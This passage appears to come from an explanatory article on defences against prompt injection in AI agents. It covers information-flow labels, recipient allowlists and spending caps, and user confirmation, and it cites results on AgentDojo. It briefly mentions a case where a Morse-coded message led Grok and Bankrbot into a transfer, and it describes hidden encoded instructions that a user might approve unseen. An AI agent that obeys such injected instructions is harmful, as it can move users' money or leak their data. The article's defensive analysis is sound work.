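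Some of this drawback comes from labels that spread too far. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, a simple system treats all of the agent's later actions as untrusted, even those the email didn't influence. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually affected each action and drops the other labels. In its test, a policy like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 actions that would have carried out an attack. However, the method is less certain, because a wrong estimate could remove a label that the system needed.

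Fixed limits are cruder but easier to check. CryptoSlate suggests a list of approved recipients and a cap on spending, both enforced by code outside the model. Either could have stopped the Morse code transfer or reduced the loss, even if Grok and Bankrbot had made the same mistake.

### Asking the user first

When an action falls outside the rules, the system can ask the user instead of blocking it. This lets many legitimate tasks proceed, but Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading them.

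In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the number of human confirmations as a measure of how well a defence works. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based systems, which had to finish tasks without human help, while undefended agents could act freely. In practice, many agents without labels ask for approval before every consequential action, whereas a system with labels needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action follows the rules.

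The agent Prudentia is given the rules in advance and plans around them. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer confirmations than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for outside text once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email listing ten tasks needs one confirmation instead of ten.

Vouching for a whole text is riskier when part of it is encoded or invisible, because the user may approve an email without seeing an instruction that the agent can read. The experiments counted confirmations on tasks without attacks and assumed the user would approve every one, so they show how often users would be interrupted but not how often they would catch a malicious request.

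Asking the user to approve individual actions avoids part of the problem, since the user can judge a payment without decoding the message that prompted it. Adversa AI recommends that the approval request show the final details of the action, such as the actual destination and the data the agent will send. A user who sees that an assistant is about to send their chat history to an unfamiliar server has good reason to refuse, regardless of what the web page contained.
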